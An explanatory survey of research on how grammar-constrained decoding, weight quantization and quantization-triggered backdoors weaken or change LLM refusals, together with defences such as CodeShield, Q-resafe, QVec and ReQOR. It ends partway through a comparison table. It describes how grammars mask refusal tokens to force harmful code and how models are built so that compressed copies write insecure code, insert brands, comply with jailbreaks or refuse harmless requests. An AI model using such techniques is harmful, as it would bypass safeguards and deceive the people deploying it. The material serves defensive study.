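A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, such as every correctly formed program in a given language. Before each token, the engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to one:

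$$P_G(v) = \frac{P(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A]}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, and $\mathbf{1}[v \in A]$ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

A grammar can remove the most likely tokens, whereas top-k and top-p remove the least likely. All three rescale the probabilities of the tokens that remain. Suppose that tokens beginning a refusal in ordinary language have a total probability of 0.98, and two tokens that could begin a program have 0.015 and 0.005. Under a grammar for that programming language, the refusal tokens drop to zero and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Random sampling without the grammar would avoid opening with a refusal in only one draw in fifty on average, but under the grammar no draw can open with a refusal in ordinary language. Greedy decoding can't bring the refusal back,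 because it picks the most likely of the remaining tokens.

Requiring the reply to be a program does not make it harmful by itself, because harmless programs are also valid. A model could even write its refusal as a comment in the program. Zhang and colleagues argue that models rarely do either because safety training teaches them to refuse in plain sentences, but teaches them very little about which program to write when they cannot reply in sentences.

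Fixing the form of a reply can also block behaviour unrelated to safety. Some models call external tools, such as a search engine, by writing a special tag. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that when a grammar restricts the output to JSON, a common data format, the model can't write that tag, so it can't call the tool while the grammar applies.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ten models. Five ran locally, four from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3 model. The other five ran on commercial services that let callers supply grammars: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and GPT-OSS-120B and two MiniMax models hosted by Fireworks AI. Two of the study's four benchmarks contain requests for malicious code, 502 in all after the researchers excluded versions with jailbreak wording. The other two contain ordinary programming exercises, which the researchers used to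 measure how much a defence impaired normal coding. The grammars were standard ones for programming languages and contained nothing malicious.

They reported an attack success rate, which counted replies with harmful content, and a stricter "malicious rate", which counted only code that appeared to do what the request asked. A judge model scored replies on both measures by reading the code. It agreed with human labels on 100 replies 87% of the time on the first measure and 85% on the second.

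The average attack success rate across the ten models rose by more than 30 percentage points. It rose from 54.9% to 81.8% on the local models and from 22.0% to 67.4% on the commercial services. The rise was probably larger on the commercial services because those models initially refused more requests. On one benchmark, the rate for a MiniMax model rose from 20.3% to 85.5%. Llama 3, which already complied with 60.3% of the requests in that benchmark, rose only to 63.4%.

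The malicious rate also rose, from 36.6% to 54.6% on the local models and from 11.0% to 36.6% on the services. It was generally lower than the attack success rate because many replies that the judge called harmful didn't amount to the program that the request described. On the larger benchmark, for example, half of GPT-5's constrained replies counted as harmful, but only 19.1% appeared to do what the request asked. For Llama 3 on the same benchmark, the malicious rate fell from 34.0% to 27.0%, while the attack success rate rose by more than 20 points. The malicious rate is the stricter measure and a better guide to practical danger, and on average it supports the same conclusion.

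A service can accept a format requirement and still leave the model a way to refuse. Anthropic's API guide, *Structured outputs*, states that a refusal takes precedence over the required format. The service marks such a reply as a refusal, and the reply may not fit the format. The constraint doesn't apply to the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a separate field for refusals, which the caller's program can check before it uses the data. Both guides concern JSON formats, and neither reports a test with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Claude, and their results for GPT-5 came from programming-language grammars. A way to refuse that is documented for JSON may not exist, or may not work as well, with those grammars.

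Someone who runs a model with full access to its token scores can interfere much more directly with the selection of its tokens. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this on four open-weight models in *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*.

### Teaching a model to be safe in code

A host can withdraw the grammar feature or check the finished code, but a developer has no control over how others run an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a safe behaviour that the model could still carry out when it had to write code. Their method, CodeShield, trains it to prefer three kinds of response to a malicious request in this order:

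$$\text{refusal in words} \;\succ\; \text{harmless code} \;\succ\; \text{harmful code}$$

Ordinary safety training teaches a model only that a refusal is better than a harmful answer. When a grammar rules out refusals by allowing only code, that training doesn't help the model choose between programs. CodeShield adds a preference for that case, so that the model should still refuse in words when it can, but when only code is allowed, it should write a program that does nothing the request asked for.

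The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard method that raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. For each of 2,000 malicious prompts, the researchers took a refusal, a harmful program that the target model had written while constrained by a grammar, and five harmless programs drawn at random from a public collection. Each harmless program appeared in two pairs, ranked below the refusal in one and above the harmful program in the other. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks.

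Zhang and colleagues used harmless programs that varied widely and had nothing to do with the prompts, because a caller who controls the grammar can exclude any single fixed response, such as a comment declining the request. They saw this weakness in GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which often answered malicious requests under a grammar with a statement that does nothing. When the researchers disallowed that statement, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3% for GPT-5 and from 53.5% to 63.8% for GPT-5-mini. Varied programs are harder to block, because a grammar that excluded every harmless program would also have to exclude most of the structures that a harmful program needs.

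Zhang and colleagues tested CodeShield on three models, along with a version of the training that used refusals and harmful code but no harmless code. The table gives the average attack success rate across the two benchmarks of malicious requests, first with free decoding and then under a Python grammar.

| Model | Training | Free decoding | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original | 28.4% | 83.1% |
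| | Refusals only | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| | CodeShield | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| | Refusals only | 34.3% | 45.5% |
| | CodeShield | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 54.5% | 66.7% |
| | Refusals only | 9.5% | 46.6% |
| | CodeShield | 4.8% | 7.9% |

The refusal-only rows are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. Refusal-only training nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's harmful replies under free decoding, but most of them returned under the grammar. A developer who tested only free decoding would have judged the two kinds of training about equally good. Qwen2.5-7B has the opposite problem. After CodeShield training, it was safer under the grammar than without it, and it still gave harmful replies to more than a fifth of requests when it could have refused in words.

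The researchers also let a second model revise the grammar for up to ten rounds, each time trying to exclude the harmless code it had just seen. Attack success stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%. They say it increased little, which is fair for the overall level, but both of Qwen2.5-7B's rates rose by about five points and one more than doubled.

The effect on useful work varied by model. Averaged over the two sets of programming exercises, the share solved on the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, a considerable loss for a coding assistant. Refusal-only training lowered that model's share slightly more, to 45.2%, so teaching it to write harmless code probably didn't cause the loss.

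Ordinary exercises don't test what happens when the model mistakes a legitimate request for a malicious one. A user who gets an unjustified refusal in words at least knows the model declined. Under a code grammar, CodeShield's intended response is a working program unrelated to the request, and an automated system might accept and run it. Security work would be the obvious place to measure this, because legitimate and malicious requests look alike there. A service could reduce the problem by reporting a refusal outside the constrained text, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for JSON.

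It's also uncertain how far the training carries over to other grammars. The attack worked about as well with C++ and Java grammars as with Python in the two models the researchers tried, but they reported the defence's results only under Python. A more general approach is to train models on whether the output is safe rather than on whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposed this because a strict choice between complying and refusing works badly when the user's intent is unclear. In principle, a model trained this way depends less on particular wording. But OpenAI introduced the approach with GPT-5, and about half of GPT-5's replies under a code grammar still counted as harmful. Training for safe output doesn't seem to be enough unless it includes the constrained formats in which people will use the model.

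## Compressed weights: what ordinary quantization does to refusal

Quantization slightly changes nearly all of a model's weights before anyone sends a request, whereas temperature, prefills and grammars leave them unchanged. Kaya notes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, and that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

### How rounding works

Most methods split the weights into small groups, often of 32 to 128, and give each group its own evenly spaced scale of allowed values. A weight $w$ becomes

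$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - z}{s}\right) + z$$

where $z$ is the lowest value on the scale and $s$ is the step between neighbouring values. Four bits can label 16 values, which are 15 steps apart from end to end. If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the bottom, so it rounds down to step 8 and becomes 0.10. A weight of 0.13 lies 8.6 steps up and becomes 0.15. No weight in this group moves by more than 0.025, but a single outlier of 1.20 would double the step, and with it the possible error for every other weight. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the step is 17 times finer.

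In Kaya's default 4-bit copies, the small rounding errors in a typical weight matrix added up to an error about 9% as large as the matrix.

People who download compressed models mostly see the names GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp. Its labels run from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and the number after the Q gives the approximate bits per weight. The popular Q4_K_M comes to about five bits once the scales are counted. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values. Both first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model. AWQ rescales the weights so that rounding does less damage where the activations are largest. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far.

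Both methods aim to keep each layer's output close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this goal is incomplete, because a model's overall output can stay close while the small part that safety training changed is lost. (PTQ is post-training quantization, meaning the rounding of a finished model.)

### Copies that keep their quality and lose refusals

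If refusal and general quality declined together, a host could test quality alone. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The 51 combinations of model and format covered seven levels of GGUF precision, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies.

Every model version got the same quality and safety tests. Of the three quality scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L compare a model's text with a reference answer, and the third measures coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar compared each version with the 16-bit version of the same model or, where there was none, with the most precise version tested.

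A row counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine rows met this rule. A tenth lost slightly too much quality but counted as a near case, which allowed a loss of up to 5 points. The table shows all ten, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
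| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A team that tested safety only when quality looked suspicious would probably have approved all of these copies, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. Two more of the 11, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would catch them. Among the milder GGUF formats, from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, no copy was a hidden danger, and the refusal rate by the judge's labels never changed by more than 2.7 points, though one Q4_K_M copy still failed the wider safety checks.

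The main judge was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with it on 89.9%, and none of the ten rows changed category. Agreement was 91.1% on plain harmful requests but only 73.8% on truthfulness. No people labelled replies, so the two judges could be making the same errors. The size of the losses also depends on the measure. By the main judge's labels, the largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, somewhat below the largest losses in the table.

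The AWQ and GPTQ results are harder to interpret because their baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series, which ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software written for those formats. If so, these rows changed the engine as well as the weights, and a difference in how the engines assemble the prompt could explain some of the lost refusals. The eight-point rises in BERTScore also look odd for a change that only rounds weights. The shortcut still fails, because a host who switches format often switches engine too, and the quality scores did not reveal the lost refusals, whatever caused them.

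Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across each model's formats. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Such a mix is likely even if quality and safety are unrelated. If each of six models had a positive or negative correlation by chance, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. The result is good evidence against a dependable link, but it doesn't establish that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models. The ten rows are stronger evidence.

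Indirect warning signs gave mixed results. The refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ copy stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, whether or not the copy had stopped refusing. The wording of refusals was more informative: copies that refused less tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four such features flagged all ten rows and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. Kadadekar fitted the index to these rows and says that it needs recalibrating elsewhere. The index also requires replies to harmful prompts, so a host who computes it has already done much of the work of a direct test.

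### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding affects refusal differently from another disturbance of the same size, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with greedy decoding. Kaya chose the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded the plan in a private repository whose history outsiders can see only on request.

In the first test, Kaya supplied the opening tokens of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests and measured how often each model went on to give harmful content. By the judge's labels, Qwen2.5-3B did so 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% in the 4-bit copy, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). By human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a much wider interval (6.0 to 33.4). The rate did not change significantly for either of the other models.

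In the second test, the models got 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points. Kaya had first seen this drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, where Qwen3-4B's compliance had seemed to rise by 10 points. On the new prompts, Llama's drop recurred, but Qwen3-4B's rise shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

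Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Kaya hadn't planned that comparison in advance. The copy's refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests barely changed.

As a baseline for both shifts, Kaya used 8-bit copies to measure how much labels ordinarily vary. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text, so any effect on refusal should be close to zero. When the start of the reply was forced, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the originals word for word, and between 3.0% and 10.1% of the labels changed, depending on the model. But the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the harmful rate moved by at most 1.2 points, and every interval included zero.

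### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

Suppose refusal is simply fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding weakens it in one model and strengthens it in another. The direction of the shift would then be a property of the model, and the details of the rounding wouldn't matter. To test this, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the rounded ones to get the rounding error $E$, and built altered copies of the form

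$$W_a = W + aE$$

With $a = 1$, this gives the same weights as the 4-bit copy. With $a = -1$, every weight moves just as far in the opposite direction, so the weight of 0.12 that rounded to 0.10 in the earlier example becomes 0.14. Copies with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 2$ have half and double the 4-bit copy's error in every weight.

Kaya also made six copies whose errors matched the quantization errors in size but had no meaningful pattern. Three copies had the real errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and the other three had random noise. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points, based on the judge's labels.

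| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half strength | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double strength | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

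The direction of the shift depends on which weights the error raised and which it lowered. The mirror images moved the models in the opposite direction from the real error, though neither shift was significant by itself, and the six patternless copies averaged close to zero in each model (+0.4 and −1.1 points). If only the error's size mattered, all of these should have moved each model the same way as the real error. The shift also grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the real error.

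This doesn't show that rounding errors are special, because the effect of almost any fixed pattern would reverse in the mirror image and grow with strength if refusal responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. One of the noise copies raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, and the three shuffled copies lowered it by nearly 5 on average, about half the real shift. With only six patternless copies per model, the effect of real rounding could be just another draw from a wide spread. Either way, a host can't tell in advance whether a particular copy will comply more or less.

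Changes in likelihood don't reliably predict changes in safety behaviour either. Llama's half-strength copy gave ordinary text almost the same probabilities as the original did, yet its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 points lower. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced likelihood the most in every model but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour unchanged.

### Why audits disagree

Audits of quantized models disagree on whether refusal falls or rises. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 variants of four models, made with six methods, and found that no method was consistently the safest.

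The paper's first version tested two models on 1,067 questions chosen to be hard, using a judge that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, a 4-bit method called QUIK barely changed the share of safe replies, from 93.1% before compression to 93.3%, while AWQ lowered it to 89.5%. The order reversed on Mistral-7B, where AWQ lowered the share from 84.8% to 83.1% and QUIK lowered it to 76.4%.

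One explanation, based on Kaya's results, is that each combination of model and method produces its own pattern of error, so no method has a fixed effect on refusal that an audit could discover. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift in Kaya's tests (4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, which fits Kadadekar's finding that it changed refusal very little.

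Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate fell by 22.7 points for the AWQ copy and 20.9 points for the GPTQ copy. Kaya found no clear change in compliance for the AWQ copy, while the GPTQ copy's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points. The two researchers built their copies with different software, so the patterns of error would differ even where the method has the same name. They also used different prompts and judges, and Kadadekar's comparison may include a change of engine. No one has yet separated the effects of these differences.

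The choice of prompts could reverse the conclusion even for a single copy. An auditor would have reported no effect for Kaya's 4-bit Llama if they had tested it only with a forced start, and would have missed the shift in Qwen2.5-3B if they had tested it only with jailbreaks.

The results at 2 bits are less mixed, at least for open-ended replies. Every 2-bit copy in the first version of Kharinaev and colleagues' study gave fewer safe replies than the original. Five linguists also labelled replies from one of these copies, of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of unsafe replies was 13.5%, against 7.4% for the original, and the share of gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, so at 2 bits the model is losing general ability as well as refusing less.

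### Repairing a compressed model

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose retraining the quantized copy to behave like the original model. They give both models the same prompts, treat the original's reply as the better one, and apply direct preference optimization, the method that CodeShield uses. To limit side effects, they change only the weights that matter most for safety. They estimate each weight's importance by multiplying its value by how strongly the model's prediction error responds to it.

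On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, this method cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. It updated the 60% of weights that "matter most", which took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. Updating all the weights took 2.1 hours and cut the rate to 1.6%, while updating only a fifth took half an hour and left it at 13.9%. Ordinary preference training, without the selection, worked about as well in the tests but took three to eight times as long, so the selection mainly saves time. The method was less successful at lower precision, leaving a rate of 12.4% at 2 bits.

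That 42.2% probably came mostly from fine-tuning rather than rounding. The figure matches the result for QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model on new data, in this case harmless conversations. QLoRA's rate was still 41.7% at 8 bits, where the rounding is far finer.

Chen and colleagues tested AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, under six altered sampling settings. The settings alone raised the full-precision model's rate from 0.3% to between 18.2% and 29.8%. The 4-bit AWQ copy scored between 30.3% and 42.4%. Its increase over the full-precision model is real, but much smaller than a comparison with 0.3% would suggest. The 8-bit copy was nearly as bad as the 4-bit one, at 29.2% to 39.1%. This is hard to reconcile with Kaya's 8-bit results, and something other than rounding error may have contributed.

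For AWQ, the researchers left the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded only the rest. This returned the rates to between 18.4% and 30.6%, about the same as at full precision. But if they used their default here too, keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the quantized model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings.

Another approach is to protect safety during the rounding. Wee and colleagues adjust how the weights are rescaled beforehand, using a loss that compares the quantized model $Q$ with both the safety-trained model and the base model it was trained from:

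$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{trained}} \,\|\, P_Q) \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P_Q)$$

Minimising the first term keeps $Q$ close to the trained model. The subtracted term rewards distance from the base model, and $\alpha$ sets how much that distance counts. The first term covers only the trained model's 500 most probable tokens, and the second covers only the 500 whose probabilities training changed most. With the whole vocabulary and a high $\alpha$, the model's ability to predict text collapsed.

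The method rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding weights alone. For Llama-2-7B, it took about 26 minutes on one A100 processor, compared with 22 minutes for the method it builds on. It needs no special safety data, but it does need the base model, which developers don't always release.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench after this treatment, compared with 57.5 for the best competing method and 62.6 at full precision. On two other models, the treatment beat the best competing method by only 0.8 and 0.3 points. The researchers appear to have chosen $\alpha$ and the number of tokens using the same benchmark, and nearby values changed the score by a point or two, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

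SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal because it asks multiple-choice questions about what is safe. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to a Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal direction had been removed. The model scored 73.9%, the same as the intact one, even though its share of safe replies to open questions had fallen from 93.1% to 63.3%. Wee and colleagues ran one test with harmful requests, in which their method had the lowest attack success rate. That evidence is more relevant, but it covers only one model, Qwen2-7B.

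Two other proposals also try to avoid full retraining. Al Hakim (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, reports that protecting the most important weights reduces the safety loss and added bias from quantization. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, explores projecting a quantized model's parameters back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

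*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore refusals that a model loses during fine-tuning for a new task. The method trains a linear classifier on each layer of the original model to separate activations from harmful and harmless requests. It then tunes the fine-tuned model's quantization settings so that harmless activations stay where they are and harmful ones move back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

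They tested this on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning it on data in which 5% of the examples were malicious. The repair cut the share of harmful replies from 40.4% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than a point. It took 1.4 hours on a professional graphics card, or about 40 minutes on a faster consumer card, and needed a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. The default precision was 8 bits, so the results don't show how well the method would work on the 4-bit copies that most people run at home.

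Tan and colleagues could choose the settings to favour refusal, which also fits Kaya's finding that the pattern of the rounding matters. An attacker can use the same freedom to plant harmful behaviour.

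## Models built to misbehave only after compression

Rounding discards information, and someone who prepares a model can exploit this. In the earlier example of a 4-bit scale with steps of 0.05, every weight between 0.075 and 0.125 becomes 0.10, so weights of 0.08 and 0.12 in the original model are identical in the compressed copy. Each of a model's billions of weights has a range like this, so a vast number of different originals round to the same copy.

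Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, define this set of originals formally. If $M$ is a model's weights and $Q$ the rounding method, the set is

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(M) = \{M' : Q(M') = Q(M)\}$$

They prove that two models in the set can behave differently even though they share one compressed copy. The proof changes one weight within its range, which shifts the original's output but leaves the copy as it was. At least one of the two originals must therefore behave differently from the copy, so a good test result for an original doesn't settle how its copy will behave. The proof holds even if the difference is tiny, though, so only experiments can show whether a safe original can have a harmful copy.

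### The evidence that it works

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that image classifiers could be built to misbehave only after quantization. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues first demonstrated this with language models. One model they altered was StarCoder-3b, which writes program code. At full precision, 82.6% of the altered model's code had no vulnerability that an automatic analyser could detect. After 8-bit quantization, this fell to 2.8%.

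The unaltered StarCoder-3b scored 70.5%, so the altered model looked safer at full precision. The altered model also did slightly better on a test of programming ability, so anyone comparing the two models' full-precision scores would have had good reason to pick it.

In Kaya's tests, ordinary 8-bit rounding hardly changed how often models gave harmful replies. A finer format like this limits accidental damage but evidently gives little protection against a model designed to exploit it. StarCoder-3b's 8-bit copy was even less secure than its two 4-bit copies, which scored 5.6% and 7.2%.

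The formats in that study round each weight by a fixed rule. The most popular GGUF formats instead use a search to find the scale that best fits each block of weights, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. The 2024 attack depended on calculating exactly which changes to the original model would leave its quantized copy intact, which was impractical with these GGUF formats. Their complexity therefore seemed to offer some protection to the many people who run models in GGUF.

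Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this complexity wasn't enough to stop an attacker, because the attack doesn't need the exact ranges. They tested three models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine GGUF formats, from 2 to 6 bits. The table shows how often each planted behaviour appeared in Llama-3.1-8B when they designed one uncompressed model to misbehave after compression to any of the nine formats.

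| Planted behaviour | Unaltered model | Altered model, full precision | Its nine compressed copies | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 28.5% | 0.0% | 55.6% to 88.7% | 88.7 |
| Inserting a brand name | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% | 85.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% | 30.1 |

The last column gives the paper's headline figures, each from the format where the attack worked best. Even the weakest results are large enough to matter, and an attacker who can target nine formats at once doesn't have to guess which one people will use.

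The same study also altered four small safety-trained models to comply with harmful requests once compressed. At full precision, the altered Llama-3.2-3B complied with none of the test's jailbreak attempts, while the unaltered model complied with 10.3%. The altered model's 4-bit GGUF copy complied with 75.0%. The compressed copies of the other three altered models complied with 92.0% to 93.7%. These changes are far larger than the shifts of 6 to 10 points that Kaya found in ordinary 4-bit copies. The altered copies almost never refused harmless requests.

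The attack was less reliable outside GGUF. With GPTQ, it still cut a small Qwen model's share of secure code from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the brand name appeared in only 1.1% of replies. Reproducing the attack may also take skill. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the published GGUF attack code did not produce a working attack in a preliminary run on a model with half a billion parameters.

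### Who uploads, who converts and who tests

In the 2024 scenario, an attacker uploads a full-precision model to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and a user downloads it and compresses it on their own machine. The attacker doesn't tamper with the conversion software or know which format the user will choose. GGUF conversion takes more computation, so an innocent third party often does it and uploads the result, and the person who runs the model may never handle the original.

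Behavioural tests can catch the behaviour only after the model has been compressed, so tests and benchmark rankings of the original model miss it. Scans for malicious code miss it too, because it lies in the values of the weights. Whoever compresses the model, the hub that hosts it and the user could each test the compressed version, but each may assume that someone else has.

A digital signature can confirm who published a file, and an independent rebuild can confirm that a compressed copy came from a given original. To see how often a rebuild is possible, Liu and Tsai checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and assessed the 198 that contained model files. None recorded the compiler settings and other details of the conversion machine, which can change the result. When they supplied missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight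 files exactly.

Rebuilding the compressed file exactly from the original model would reveal tampering by whoever converted it. But if the original was built to misbehave after compression, a correct conversion always produces the harmful copy, and the rebuild matches it. Liu and Tsai say their method can't detect this attack.

An attacker can also poison just an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that behaves well with the full-precision base model but changes the system's decisions when attached to a quantized copy, even though the base model itself can be trustworthy. The adapter's weights look statistically normal, so the proposed defence is to run it on tasks with known answers, first with the full-precision base and then with the exact quantized base that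 the host will use.

None of these studies reports such a model outside research, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because most of the researchers built their own altered models and did not search hubs for others. Hubs may not be checking for them either. Egashira and colleagues wrote in 2024 that popular hubs did no thorough testing of quantized models. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) found no documented functional testing at any of the registries it examined.

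Patodiya then tested 305 files, 291 of them compressed, from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Five of the seven exactly matched Patodiya's own conversions of the original weights, so nobody had tampered with them after conversion. They failed because their precision was too low. If files that fail this badly can appear in an official library, a subtler fault could easily go unnoticed.

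Patodiya's screen needs only about 30 seconds of text generation per file, so a hub could run it on the low-precision files most likely to fail, but it wouldn't find most planted behaviour. One altered Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.5% on a programming test after 4-bit conversion, close to its 39.1% at full precision, while 80% of its code in the security test was insecure. A hub would have to test for security and refusals as well as for whether the model works.

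### Repairing a suspect model

The simplest repair is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. The attack depends on each weight staying within its range, and noise pushes some weights out. Egashira and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The right amount of noise raised the share of secure code in the 8-bit copy from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting the model's other scores. A tenth of that amount raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's programming ability.

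The right amount also varies between models. In the 2025 GGUF tests, the level that worked best for Qwen2.5-3B noticeably degraded Llama-3.1-8B, which needed only a tenth as much. To find the right level, a host has to measure the planted behaviour at several settings, which it can't do without knowing what the attacker planted.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace the random noise with a deliberate shift. Their method, QVec, rounds the model once, records how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights in the opposite direction before rounding again:

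$$W' = W - \alpha\,(Q(W) - W)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The shift goes in the same direction as Kaya's mirror-image copies, which tended to reverse the effect of ordinary rounding. When compressed, an altered Gemma-2B model inserted a brand name in 80% to 93% of its replies before the repair and 0.07% after it. But in one 4-bit format, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.9 to 31.9. The method doesn't cover attacks that corrupt the conversion software, or harmful behaviour already active at full precision.

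Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, correct the compressed model's calculations instead of changing the weights before rounding. They run the compressed model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer they give the original and compressed versions the same input and record how their outputs differ. A small added component then restores the original's output in the directions where the two differ most:

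$$f^{*}(z) = f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)P$$

Here $z$ is the input to the layer, $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the layer's original and compressed versions, and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. Giving both versions the same input separates the error that the layer adds from the errors carried over from earlier layers. The method works without knowledge of the attack, and it didn't harm clean models, so a host could apply it routinely.

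The table compares this method with noise, QVec and QuantGuard, which uses 1,000 harmless examples to adjust whether individual weights round up or down. The second column gives the average over three attacks and three planted behaviours on Llama-3.2-3B. The third covers a newer attack on several models, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The last column gives the change in MMLU score on Llama-3.2-3B relative to the undefended copy.

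| Defence | Older attacks, success rate | Newer attack, success rate | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 68.2% | – |
| Noise | 0.4% | 58.7% | +0.7 |
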